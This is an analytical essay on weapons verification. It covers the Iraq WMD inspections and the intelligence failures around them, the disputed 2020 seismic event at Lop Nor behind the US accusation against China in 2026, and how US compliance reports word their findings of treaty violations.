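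UNSCOM never claimed that these weapons existed, but politicians were less careful. In September 2002 Blair told Parliament that some of the material was "missing and unaccounted for". The word "missing" implied that the material had been there, and the Iraq Inquiry (2016) noted that his government's dossier on Iraq did not use it. In a private session of the Security Council in February 2003, the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, argued that Iraq had certainly once had such weapons and that, without evidence of their destruction, governments had to assume they still existed.

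It was a mistake to conclude that Iraq still had the weapons it could not account for, just as it would have been a mistake to accuse Japan of diverting the plutonium missing at Tokai. The Japanese operator could open its equipment and look for the plutonium, but Iraq could not produce weapons it had destroyed eleven years earlier. Iraq's UN ambassador quoted to the Security Council an Arabic proverb that an empty hand has nothing to give.

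One argument for Straw's rule is that the Security Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq, and a state that has lied about its weapons can hardly expect others to presume its innocence. But the burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, not how likely the weapons are to exist. After the war, Blix (2003) wrote in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that something exists because it is unaccounted for.

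### Nearly a thousand inspections

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 under a new Security Council resolution that demanded Iraq's immediate, unconditional and active cooperation. Blix now led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. By the time the inspectors left in March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The inspectors arrived without notice, and Iraq never refused them entry.

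The inspectors did find one clear violation. A new Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud 2, had flown 183 km in a test, 33 km over the limit. Iraq disputed the finding, then accepted it and began to destroy the missiles. UNMOVIC had supervised the destruction of 50 of the 75 deployed missiles by the time it had to leave.

Inspections of sites named by intelligence agencies were the fairest test of the accusation, because those agencies claimed to know that the weapons existed. Blix's teams made about 30 such inspections and found something at only three sites: old nuclear documents in a scientist's home, illegally imported rocket engines, and some empty chemical warheads. British officials had passed on information about 19 sites, and the inspectors reached about half of them (the counts vary). An Associated Press review in January, *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'*, looked at 13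 major sites named by American and British agencies and found no reports of revived weapons work at any of them.

In January, Blix told the Security Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. On 7 March, in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) described faster Iraqi cooperation and said that the remaining questions would take months to resolve, not weeks or years. His teams had found no mobile or underground weapons facilities. At the same meeting, less than two weeks before the invasion began, ElBaradei said that his inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

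### How much thirty empty searches should count

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has hidden stocks, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the stocks exist, each search of a site named by an intelligence agency has a probability q of finding some. If they do not exist, every search fails. Assuming that the searches are independent, Bayes' rule gives, after n failures,

odds that stocks exist = 9 × (1 − q)^n

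With q at 10%, thirty failures reduce the odds to 9 × 0.042, or about 0.38 to 1, which is a probability of 28%. The result depends on how well the analyst thinks Iraq could hide things:

| Assumption if stocks exist | After 10 empty searches | After 20 | After 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each search has a 10% chance of success | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Each search has a 5% chance of success | 84% | 76% | 66% |
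| Even chance that Iraq can hide everything; otherwise 10% per search | 86% | 83% | 82% |
| Iraq can certainly hide everything | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Many officials reasoned as in the last row. In January 2003 a White House spokesman told reporters, according to Dawn, "The problem with guns that are hidden is you can't see their smoke." In February, British defence intelligence staff wrote that Iraq was keeping banned material in any one place for at most 24 hours. The office of Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, conceded that few of the searches based on British tips had succeeded, but added that they had "revealed the Iraqi game". If the stocks are certain to escape every search, an empty search is equally likely whether they exist or not. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so no number of inspections can change the analyst's estimate.

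After the 1990s, it was reasonable to worry about concealment. The third row shows that even an analyst who gives perfect concealment only an even chance will hardly change his mind. But Iraq could have kept moving its stocks out of the way only if it had known where the inspectors were going. The inspectors told their Iraqi escorts when and where to meet but not the destination, and Blix saw no sign that the Iraqis had found out in advance. Iraq could still have easily hidden a few documents or a prototype, but it would have been much harder to hide hundreds of tons of chemical agents, and the plants to make them, from unannounced visits for nearly four months.

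The searches were not really independent either, because a few intelligence agencies had supplied all the tips. If their sources were bad, the inspectors were looking in the wrong places, and finding nothing there is little direct evidence about the stocks. It is considerable evidence against the sources, however, and much of the original 90% probability depended on them. Suppose the analyst gives the sources an 80% chance of being good. If they are good, the stocks exist and each search has a 10% chance of success. If they are bad, every search fails and there is a 50% chance that the stocks exist. The starting probability that the stocks exist is again 90%. After thirty failures, the probability that the sources are good falls to about 14%, and that the stocks exist to 57%.

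Blix said in 2010 that London and Washington should have realised from the empty sites that their sources were poor. On 20 February 2003 he had told Blair that the intelligence was "not all that compelling" and that there might not be much in Iraq after all, though he still tended to think the country was hiding something. Blair answered that British intelligence was clear.

A probability of 57% was a good reason to keep inspecting, but not to start a war. The best argument against waiting was that Iraq was cooperating only because an army was on its border, and the army could not stay there indefinitely. Blix agreed about why Iraq was cooperating, but he thought a smaller force might have kept up the pressure. By March there were 250,000 troops in the region and the hot season was approaching, so the military timetable did not allow the months of further inspections he wanted.

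### Error, pressure or Iraqi ambiguity?

After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and questioned its officials. A presidential panel, the WMD Commission, summarised the group's 2004 findings in its own report the next year and concluded that the main judgments of October 2002 "were all wrong". The group had found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its capacity for nuclear weapons after 1991, no evidence of biological stockpiles or mobile production plants, and no substantial chemical stockpile.

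Butler and the commission both favoured honest error as the explanation. Butler's team found no deliberate distortion by politicians, according to the Acronym Institute, but too much reliance on Iraqi dissidents. It also found that when evidence on chemical and biological weapons was ambiguous, British analysts tended to infer that banned programmes existed. The commission blamed poor sources and analysts who rarely questioned their assumptions. It found no analyst who had changed a judgment under political pressure, but it had no authority to investigate how politicians had used the intelligence.

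Blix's opinion is good evidence for this explanation. He had UNSCOM's files and no reason to please the White House, and in the autumn of 2002 he too believed that Iraq had kept some weapons. He did not say so publicly because he thought his job was to look for evidence and that governments should make any accusations.

Honest error does not explain why politicians sounded so certain. In a 2004 analysis the Carnegie Endowment argued that American and British officials had gone far beyond the intelligence in their public statements, and the documents support this. The secret American estimate began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks many changes in the public version, including the removal of "We judge that". The public version also left out the State Department bureau's dissent.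 Blair called the British intelligence "extensive, detailed and authoritative", although the Joint Intelligence Committee had clearly identified gaps in it. He warned that Iraq might have a nuclear weapon within a year or two if it could buy the fissile material, but did not mention the committee's judgment that Iraq could not make one while sanctions remained effective.

Pressure probably also affected which questions went unasked. The Iraq Inquiry found that "at no stage" had officials examined the hypothesis that Iraq might no longer have such weapons, as quoted in Middle East Eye's *Chilcot report on intelligence failings by the UK government*. Without that alternative, analysts could ask only whether a search that found nothing was consistent with hidden stocks, and it always was. In October 2002 they could blame this gap in their analysis on the lack of inspectors. By March 2003 they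 had the results of hundreds of inspections, but the two governments had troops ready to invade and little interest in a new assessment.

Iraq contributed a great deal to the mistake. It had lied through the early 1990s, and it destroyed weapons in a way nobody could verify. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam also wanted to keep Iran afraid of weapons he no longer had, which made a convincing denial difficult. Blix thought that Iraq resisted American surveillance flights out of wounded pride, since it objected less when he proposed adding French, Russian and German aircraft.

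All this explains the strong suspicion at the start of the inspections, but much less why it survived them. By then Iraq had opened its sites and, from February, was offering names of witnesses and digging up the remains of destroyed bombs. The governments that had the inspectors' results and still described the weapons as a fact were mainly responsible for keeping the suspicion alive.

### The costs

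By July 2009 the invasion and the violence that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians, and displaced more than a million people, according to the public statement that introduced the Iraq Inquiry's report. The war also ended an effective inspection system. In comments on the Iraq Survey Group's report, UNMOVIC (2004) pointed out that the group itself had acknowledged several times that UN inspections were effective in keeping Iraq from acquiring banned weapons again.

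The damage to British credibility became clear ten years later. In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The Joint Intelligence Committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible, and the prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support a military response in principle. He published the committee's conclusions, told MPs that nobody could be 100% certain, and admitted that "the well of public opinion was well and truly poisoned by the Iraq episode".

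The House of Commons rejected his motion by 285 votes to 272. Some members opposed another war in the Middle East, and many wanted to hear from UN inspectors first. The inspectors confirmed the use of sarin less than three weeks later, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets.

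## The seismic event near Lop Nor in June 2020 and the accusation of 2026

In February 2026, the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, a desert site in the north-west of the country. The only public evidence for this particular test is a very small seismic signal, and the dispute is unresolved. UN inspectors were able to investigate the sarin attack near Damascus, but no inspectorate has the right to visit Lop Nor.

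### The charge and the denial

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one in June 2020, and had hidden its activities by decoupling. He also said that China had been preparing tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He did not say that China had carried out a test of that size, although *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026), in China's main English-language newspaper, reported that he had.

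On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw, a nuclear scientist, gave details at a think tank in Washington. In the transcript, Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026), he says the event occurred at 09:18 GMT and had a magnitude of 2.75, as recorded by a monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nor. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. He said it did not look like an earthquake or like mining, where crews set off many charges in quick succession.

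The Chinese foreign ministry had already called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. WTOP reported that China's ambassador repeated this to the Conference on Disarmament. President Trump had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries in October 2025, over three months before DiNanno spoke. His order gives the American government a motive for the accusation but does not make the accusation false.

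### What the monitoring network recorded

The CTBTO, which is preparing to verify the test ban, has 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities in operation. They record seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactivity. On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected no event on the day of the alleged test "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". After further questions, he said in a statement from the CTBTO (2026) that it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw gave. They were far below the level of about 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a test, so he could not assess their cause with confidence.

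The second statement is better, because data that cannot establish what caused an event cannot rule out a nuclear test either.

The 500-tonne figure is the level at which the network can identify a test, not the smallest explosion it can detect. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, Floyd (2026) told diplomats that the instruments register extremely small events but that nobody can determine the origin of all of them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites two experts at a Livermore research centre who think the network might detect explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites, because analysts can search for signals that resemble recordings of earlier tests.

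In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the seismologist Ivan Kitov applied this kind of search to the days around the alleged test. He used recordings of 76 known events in the region as templates and searched by computer for similar wave shapes in the records of 21 to 23 June, covering an area roughly 750 km across. The network's official bulletin lists one event there in those three days. Kitov found 30, including 12 on 22 June. Two thirds occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that most were blasts at open-pit mines or other industrial activity.

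Kitov knew the date of the alleged test but not the time, so he did not try to identify it among his 30 events. No analyst has reviewed these events, and some may be spurious. But his results make it likely that the region has several small tremors or blasts every day that never appear in the official bulletin.

### What one good station can show

The CTBTO's detections of both events come from the Makanchi station, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Makanchi is an array of sensors spread over several kilometres, so it can measure an event's distance and also its direction, which it gets from the order in which a wave reaches the sensors. At 720 km, however, a 5-degree error in direction shifts the estimated location by about 63 km.

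The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are about 60 km apart, but both could have come from the same place if the coordinates are inaccurate. As Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* explains, an underground explosion can cause a second shock when the cavity it leaves collapses. A pair of shocks can also be two earthquakes. If the coordinates are right, the second event was too far from the first to be a collapse. Yeaw spoke of a single explosion and did not mention a second event.

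NORSAR, the Norwegian centre that had corrected the American mistake over the Kara Sea, also found a small signal from the region at 09:18. The signal had a high P/S ratio, as explosions tend to. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the accusation. Earthquakes send out stronger S waves in some directions than in others, and a single station may be in a direction where they are weak. With stations all around the source, seismologists could average out this effect. They could also estimate the depth, as they eventually did for the Kara Sea earthquake.

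Even a perfect seismic record would not distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the right size, so Yeaw was wrong to tell his audience that the nuclear chain reaction was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs". *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) reports Yeaw's own estimate that the signal would fit either a 10-ton nuclear explosion in hard rock or 5 tons of conventional explosive.

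*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the Polish institute PISM, lists a large conventional blast and a subcritical experiment, which the treaty permits, among the innocent explanations. The blast seems more likely, since the Soviet steel vessels that Ford mentions for contained weapons experiments could withstand up to 50 kg of TNT, a hundredth of the amount needed to explain the signal.

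### How decoupling stretches the estimate

A bomb in close contact with rock crushes it and sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb is in the middle of a large enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure, and the walls transmit much weaker waves. The decoupling factor is the number of times smaller the explosion then appears:

actual yield = apparent yield × decoupling factor

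The highest factor on record is 70, in a cavity in salt. For hard rock, Liang cites factors of 20 to 40 from a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. Kitov gives 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities. Ben Dando of NORSAR told Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, that without decoupling the 2020 signal would correspond to perhaps tens of tons. The possible yields therefore cover a wide range:

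| Position of the bomb | Decoupling factor | Yield if the signal looks like 10 tons | Yield if it looks like 30 tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In contact with rock | 1 | 10 tons | 30 tons |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 tons | 150 to 300 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 200 to 400 tons | 600 to 1,200 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 700 tons | 2,100 tons |

Experts disagree about which row could apply. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the think tank CSIS, Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site well suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock. A salt lake on the surface does not mean there is a thick body of salt underneath, so the last row needs more evidence than the others.

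Decoupling makes the accusation hard to refute, because a weak signal is compatible with a large test. With a big enough cavity and a small enough bomb, a test could even produce no detectable signal. But the weak signal isn't evidence that China used decoupling, since a small explosion in solid rock could look identical at Makanchi. The claim that China did so must either rest on other intelligence or be an assumption.

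Hiding a test in a cavity would have consequences that someone could check. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The builders would have to remove some 33,500 cubic metres of rock and put it somewhere. He adds that gas from the explosion can seep out through cracks in hard rock, which would reveal the test to anyone sampling the air nearby.

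Satellite images have so far not shown whether the event was a nuclear test. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They call the result inconclusive, because a test could have taken place in another part of the large site or left no mark on the surface. Most of the digging for a cavity would also have taken place before the first image.

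### The accusers' strongest case

The best argument for the charge is that the US government probably knows more than it has published. Christopher Ford, who once held DiNanno's position, points out that officials described the yields of tests that China was still preparing. Seismic data can't show the yield of a test that hasn't happened, so this must come from intelligence. He also recalls that the State Department's compliance report of June 2020, which he helped to prepare, described extensive digging at Lop Nor, the use of explosive containment chambers, and interruptions to the data from China's monitoring stations. The report referred readers with clearance to a secret annex. The State Department had finished drafting the report before 22 June, so the suspicion predates the tremor.

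Ford supports small American nuclear tests in response, so he is not neutral, but his argument about the preparations is sound. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies China's nuclear programme, also takes the charge seriously. He told Brumfiel that it is consistent with years of activity at the site, where satellite images show at least one new tunnel, and that secret intelligence may support it.

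China would have reasons to test. It has held only 45 acknowledged tests, against more than a thousand by the United States, so it would learn more from each new one. According to the National Academy report that Liang cites, tests under 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and tests of up to a kiloton could help improve warhead designs. The hawkish think tank FDD (2026) says that US intelligence linked the 2020 test to tactical weapons and to missiles with several warheads. The Polish study notes, however, that China can enlarge its arsenal without new tests, because it used its last tests in the 1990s to develop modern missile warheads.

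How much the tremor adds to the secret evidence depends on how officials came to connect it with a test. Kitov's rate of ten small events a day is about 3,650 a year in the region. Suppose that one in a hundred is close enough to Lop Nor for a single station to place it there, and that a tenth of those look like explosions. Somebody searching a year of records would then find three or four suspicious events even if China had never tested. The chance of finding one on any given day would be only about 1%, so the tremor would be strong confirmation if an intelligence source had named 22 June before anyone looked for a signal.

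If analysts knew only that the site was busy, the tremor is much weaker evidence of a nuclear test. The 2020 compliance report said that China might be preparing to operate Lop Nor all year round, in which case activity there would not point to a test on any particular date. In 1997, American analysts mistook an earthquake for a nuclear explosion because they had seen preparations at a Russian test site.

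American officials have not said which of these happened. When reporters asked whether the conclusion rested on more than the seismic record, Yeaw declined to answer and invited other countries' seismologists to look at the data. He has not explained the delay of more than five years either. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments with underground explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts reinterpret the old data. A newspaper column republished by the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) speculates that machine learning helped them.

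The public evidence justifies an alarm and a demand for an explanation from China. It makes an explosion near Lop Nor plausible, but it is far too weak for anyone to be as certain as Yeaw that there was an explosion at all, let alone a nuclear one. The secret evidence may be good enough to justify the accusation, but since the intelligence about Iraq's weapons was wrong, other governments have reason to ask to see the evidence before they accept the accusation.

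### Evidence that would settle the question

Records from a second station, preferably on another side of Lop Nor, would help most in determining the event's location and depth. China presumably has seismographs much closer than Makanchi and could publish their records. It could also produce documents showing an ordinary blast at 09:18, if there was one. The United States could share whatever evidence led it to that date, perhaps privately with a few governments that could check it.

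Proving that an explosion was nuclear requires finding its radioactive products. The test ban treaty provides for on-site inspections, but only after it enters into force. That requires ratification by all 44 listed countries, and nine, including China and the United States, have not ratified. Until all nine do, no one can demand an inspection or use the treaty's formal procedure for asking China to explain the event.

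An inspection now would also be much harder than one in 2020. Any radioactive gases from a test would have decayed, so inspectors would probably have to drill into the right cavity, where longer-lived fission products would remain. The treaty also limits each inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, which is too small an area to include both of the places where the CTBTO located the events. Finding nothing would therefore not clear China unless the inspectors had first located the source.

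### From public accusation to quiet talks

Yeaw said in February that China had received diplomatic cables about the matter, but did not say when. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposed technical talks on voluntary measures for detecting very small tests. In the association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, he warned that American tests in response would lead other countries to test as well. Yeaw continued to link American testing to the suspected Chinese tests. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reported in August that he thought they justified preparing for the United States to resume testing.

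In September the Wall Street Journal revealed that the two governments had been holding confidential talks about China's arsenal amid American doubts about its compliance with the test ban, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to study how to detect a decoupled explosion. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026) adds that the explosion released radioactive tracers. The results should narrow the range of yields that could fit a weak signal, but only if scientists allow for the differences between the rock in Nevada and the rock at Lop Nor. American estimates of Soviet yields were wrong for years because analysts did not allow enough for such a difference.

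A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), and officials had discussed visits to American weapons laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. A summary by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), adds that the United States was also willing to discuss visits to test sites, and that China still refused any talks that might limit its arsenal. The discussions were preliminary, and Trump and Xi Jinping had not talked about visits when they met in September.

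A visit to Lop Nor might reveal something about the event of 22 June 2020 if the visitors could choose which tunnels to enter and take samples there, whereas a tour of laboratories would reveal nothing about it. The two governments could also set off a chemical explosion of known size at the site and record it at Makanchi, much as the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's tests in 1988. Seismologists could then compare its signal with the one from 2020. When a reporter mentioned the 1988 experiment to Yeaw in February, he agreed that there were "things we could creatively think about".

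## How the United States words its findings of treaty violations

DiNanno accused China in a speech, but the US government also makes such charges formally, in a yearly report to Congress on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The first edition, in January 1984, included the charges about large nuclear tests, toxin warfare and the Krasnoyarsk radar.

### Who writes the report

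A law reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* requires the president to send the report to six congressional committees by 15 April each year. The Secretary of State prepares it after consulting the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the country's most senior military officer. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, must agree to it. Congress added the requirement for agreement from intelligence officials in 1998. In the 1980s an interagency Arms Control Verification Committee prepared the reports, according to Carlucci's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*.

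The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the latest public edition, explains that officials compare a country's conduct with the precise language of its obligation. They use intelligence, inspections, open sources, diplomatic exchanges and information from the country itself. The intelligence agencies supply the facts, and the State Department provides the legal expertise. A typical entry gives the finding, followed by the conduct behind it, an analysis and an account of what diplomats have done about it.

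How much the US government has to prove depends on which obligation it says a country has violated. In the 2025 edition of its compliance report, the State Department judged that Iran was not making a nuclear weapon but was violating its duty to accept IAEA safeguards. One of the grounds was a discrepancy of about 30 kg of natural uranium, which the IAEA said Iran's measurement errors could not explain. The department did not have to show that Iran had diverted the uranium, because it based the finding on Iran's failure to resolve the IAEA's questions.

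The law requires an unclassified report, with classified annexes where necessary. Officials can confine the intelligence, and sometimes the finding itself, to the annexes. Once they report a significant issue, they must discuss it every year until it is resolved.

### What the words mean

In his 1984 message, published by the Reagan Library (1984), the president told Congress that "violations and probable violations" had occurred on seven issues. The wording varied from charge to charge. On one missile issue the administration called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" and still found a probable violation. Later evidence makes it possible to compare some of the wording with the facts:

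| Charge in January 1984 | Wording | Later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret biological weapons programme | Violation | Correct |
| Toxin warfare in Asia | Violation | Very little evidence still supports it |
| Radar at Krasnoyarsk | "Almost certainly" a violation | Correct, and the Soviet government admitted it |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | "Likely" violation | At most a few tests slightly over the limit |

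Four charges are too few to measure how reliable the wording was, but the worst mistake was among the charges stated without a hedge. The administration combined the biological programme and the toxin attacks in one sentence, declaring that the Soviet Union had "repeatedly violated" its obligations. A reader could not tell that the evidence for the two was so different.

The State Department now uses a simpler scale. A "violation" is conduct that the United States "has determined" to be contrary to a binding obligation. A "compliance concern" means that the government has reason to believe a country may have broken an obligation but can't make a determination because the facts or the law are uncertain. For political promises that are not legally binding, the department uses "adherence" instead of "compliance". It can also decline to make a charge. In 2025 it wrote that the evidence did not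 support a conclusion that Burma had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it was still concerned about past nuclear work there.

These definitions set no standard of proof, because the department does not say how much uncertainty is too much for a determination. A "concern" could mean that officials see a 20% chance of a violation, or an 85% chance with one legal point unsettled, which makes the term less informative than the old "likely violation."

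American intelligence analysts have a more exact vocabulary. Since 2015 their rules on analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, have tied expressions of likelihood to ranges:

| Expression | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
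| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, a "likely" violation meets the usual standard in American civil lawsuits, more probable than not, but falls short of the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts do not define the criminal standard as a number, but American judges surveyed have put it at about 90% on average. A "likely" violation also falls short of the 80% probability that the rule in the first section required when a false accusation did four times the damage of leaving a violator unaccused.

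The compliance report does not commit its drafters to the intelligence scale, which did not exist in the 1980s. The word "confidence" can also confuse readers because its meaning varies. Intelligence analysts use it for the quality of the evidence behind a judgment, and under their rules they must not combine it with a likelihood in one sentence. On Harold Brown's 1979 scale it meant the probability of detection, and O'Neill records that "low confidence" covered 10 to 50%. The verb the State Department favours, "assesses", marks a statement as a judgment but does not give a probability.

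### Russia and the intermediate-range missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), written while Ford was a senior State Department official, traces the department's yearly findings on the treaty. From 2010 to 2013 the department wrote each year that no issues had come up, although Russia had begun flight tests of a banned cruise missile in 2008. American diplomats raised the matter privately in May 2013, and in July 2014 the department announced that it had "determined" Russia to be in violation.

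The public wording therefore went from no issue to a violation in one year, without a published "concern" in between. Anyone who had read the earlier editions as showing compliance would have been wrong.

Congress responded that December with a law that requires much less evidence to start a review of a possible violation than the State Department needs for a finding. If the secretary of defense finds "substantial reason to believe" that a foreign activity not covered in the latest report may be inconsistent with a treaty and seriously threatens American security, the secretary must notify the president. The State Department then arranges a review and sends Congress the result within 60 days.

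The finding on the missile stayed the same in every later edition, while officials gradually said more about the evidence. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Together the tests showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia replied that the missile could not reach that range.

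In December 2018 the United States declared Russia to be in "material breach" of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and it left the treaty the following August. "Material breach" is a harsher term than "violation" because it means a breach serious enough to let the other side suspend a treaty. It does not express more certainty about the facts.

### Russia's alleged low-yield tests

The findings on small nuclear tests are harder to follow because they concern several obligations at once. In a supercritical experiment, the nuclear chain reaction sustains itself and grows. The United States holds that the 1996 test ban forbids any such experiment, however small, and calls this the "zero-yield" standard. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, also describes supercritical experiments as violations of the ban. But the United States has not ratified the ban, so the State Department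 does not assess compliance with it. The department instead judges Russia and China by their voluntary moratoria on testing, which are political promises. Russia is also legally bound by the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to give notice of its tests.

| Edition | Russia | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | No sign that it broke its moratorium | No sign that it broke its moratorium |
| 2014–2018 | No public finding | No public finding |
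| 2019 | Has conducted tests that created nuclear yield | "Probably" carried out "tests or experiments" in 2018, which raises concerns |
| 2020 | Has failed to keep to the zero-yield standard | Activities "raise concerns" |
| 2025 | Nothing new, but earlier concerns remain | Nothing new, but earlier concerns remain |

The wording on Russia quickly became more certain in 2019. In May the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. That year's edition stated, without "probably", that the United States "has assessed that Russia has conducted nuclear weapons tests that have created nuclear yield".

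The department has reported only a concern, however, about whether Russia has met its duty to give notice. In 2020 it said that Russia "may be" testing in a way that releases nuclear energy from the container holding the explosion, which would require notice. Analysts can be confident that an experiment produced nuclear yield but much less sure that Russia had to give notice. For example, if they are 80% sure that it produced yield, and think there is a 60% chance that energy escaped if it did, the probability that Russia had to give notice is 48%.

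The 2025 edition described the same history in stronger words. The U.S. State Department wrote that earlier reports had assessed that Russia conducted "supercritical nuclear weapons tests" without notice. A few lines later, it again called the matter a concern and mentioned uncertainty about Russia's activities. When DiNanno cited the finding in Geneva in February 2026, he said, according to KION, that Russia had failed to maintain its moratorium by conducting such tests. His statement fairly summarizes the department's finding about the moratorium but omits its doubt about Russia's compliance with the treaty.

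### China: from "concerns" to an accusation

As Liang points out, the department did not conclude that China had violated the test ban, though its 2019 wording can read like an accusation. The phrase "tests or experiments" can include experiments that produce no nuclear yield, which a moratorium allows.

The 2020 edition was even vaguer. The United States could not "rule out the possibility" that China had acted inconsistently with its moratorium. That wording is true at any probability above zero, so it gives almost no indication of how likely the activity was.

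The test allegedly took place in June 2020, but TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) notes that the compliance report of April 2025 did not mention it. The Pentagon's report on Chinese military power that December did not mention it either. In February 2026, DiNanno announced that the government "is aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests".

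"Is aware that" presents the tests as known facts and doesn't correspond to a level on either scale. His colleague Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" of anything but an explosion, which would roughly correspond to "very likely" or "almost certain". Brumfiel reported that Yeaw also called the signal "quite consistent" with a nuclear test. This is a much weaker claim, because the signal is also consistent with a chemical explosion.

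The jump may have come about because the charge had been in a secret annex for years, because analysts reinterpreted old data, or because officials lowered their threshold for speaking publicly. Outsiders cannot tell which, partly because DiNanno made the charge in a speech. The law on the yearly report requires the Director of National Intelligence to agree to the report and a detailed account of the evidence to be provided, at least in classified form. Neither requirement applies to a speech, although agencies may well have reviewed this one.

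A 2026 edition would show whether the intelligence agencies support a formal finding against China. The law required it by 15 April, but none seems to have become public by early December. If the president misses the deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June. In October Daryl Kimball told diplomats at the United Nations that nobody had independently confirmed the charges against China and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

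### Do the reports show enough?

The most common criticism is that the State Department makes claims without showing enough evidence for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, a response to the 2020 edition, complained that the charges about Russian and Chinese tests came without public evidence, which is a fair objection. It also noted the department's admission that it did not know how many supercritical experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019. This admission weakens the finding less than it seems to, because the finding covered more than twenty years, not just 2019.

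The critics also suspected that the Trump administration was using the report to justify leaving treaties. The 2020 edition gave three and a half pages to Russia's 1991 and 1992 promises to eliminate some short-range nuclear weapons, although these were unilateral and had no verification. According to the federation, the edition failed to mention that a planned American cruise missile would break the United States' own pledge from the same period.

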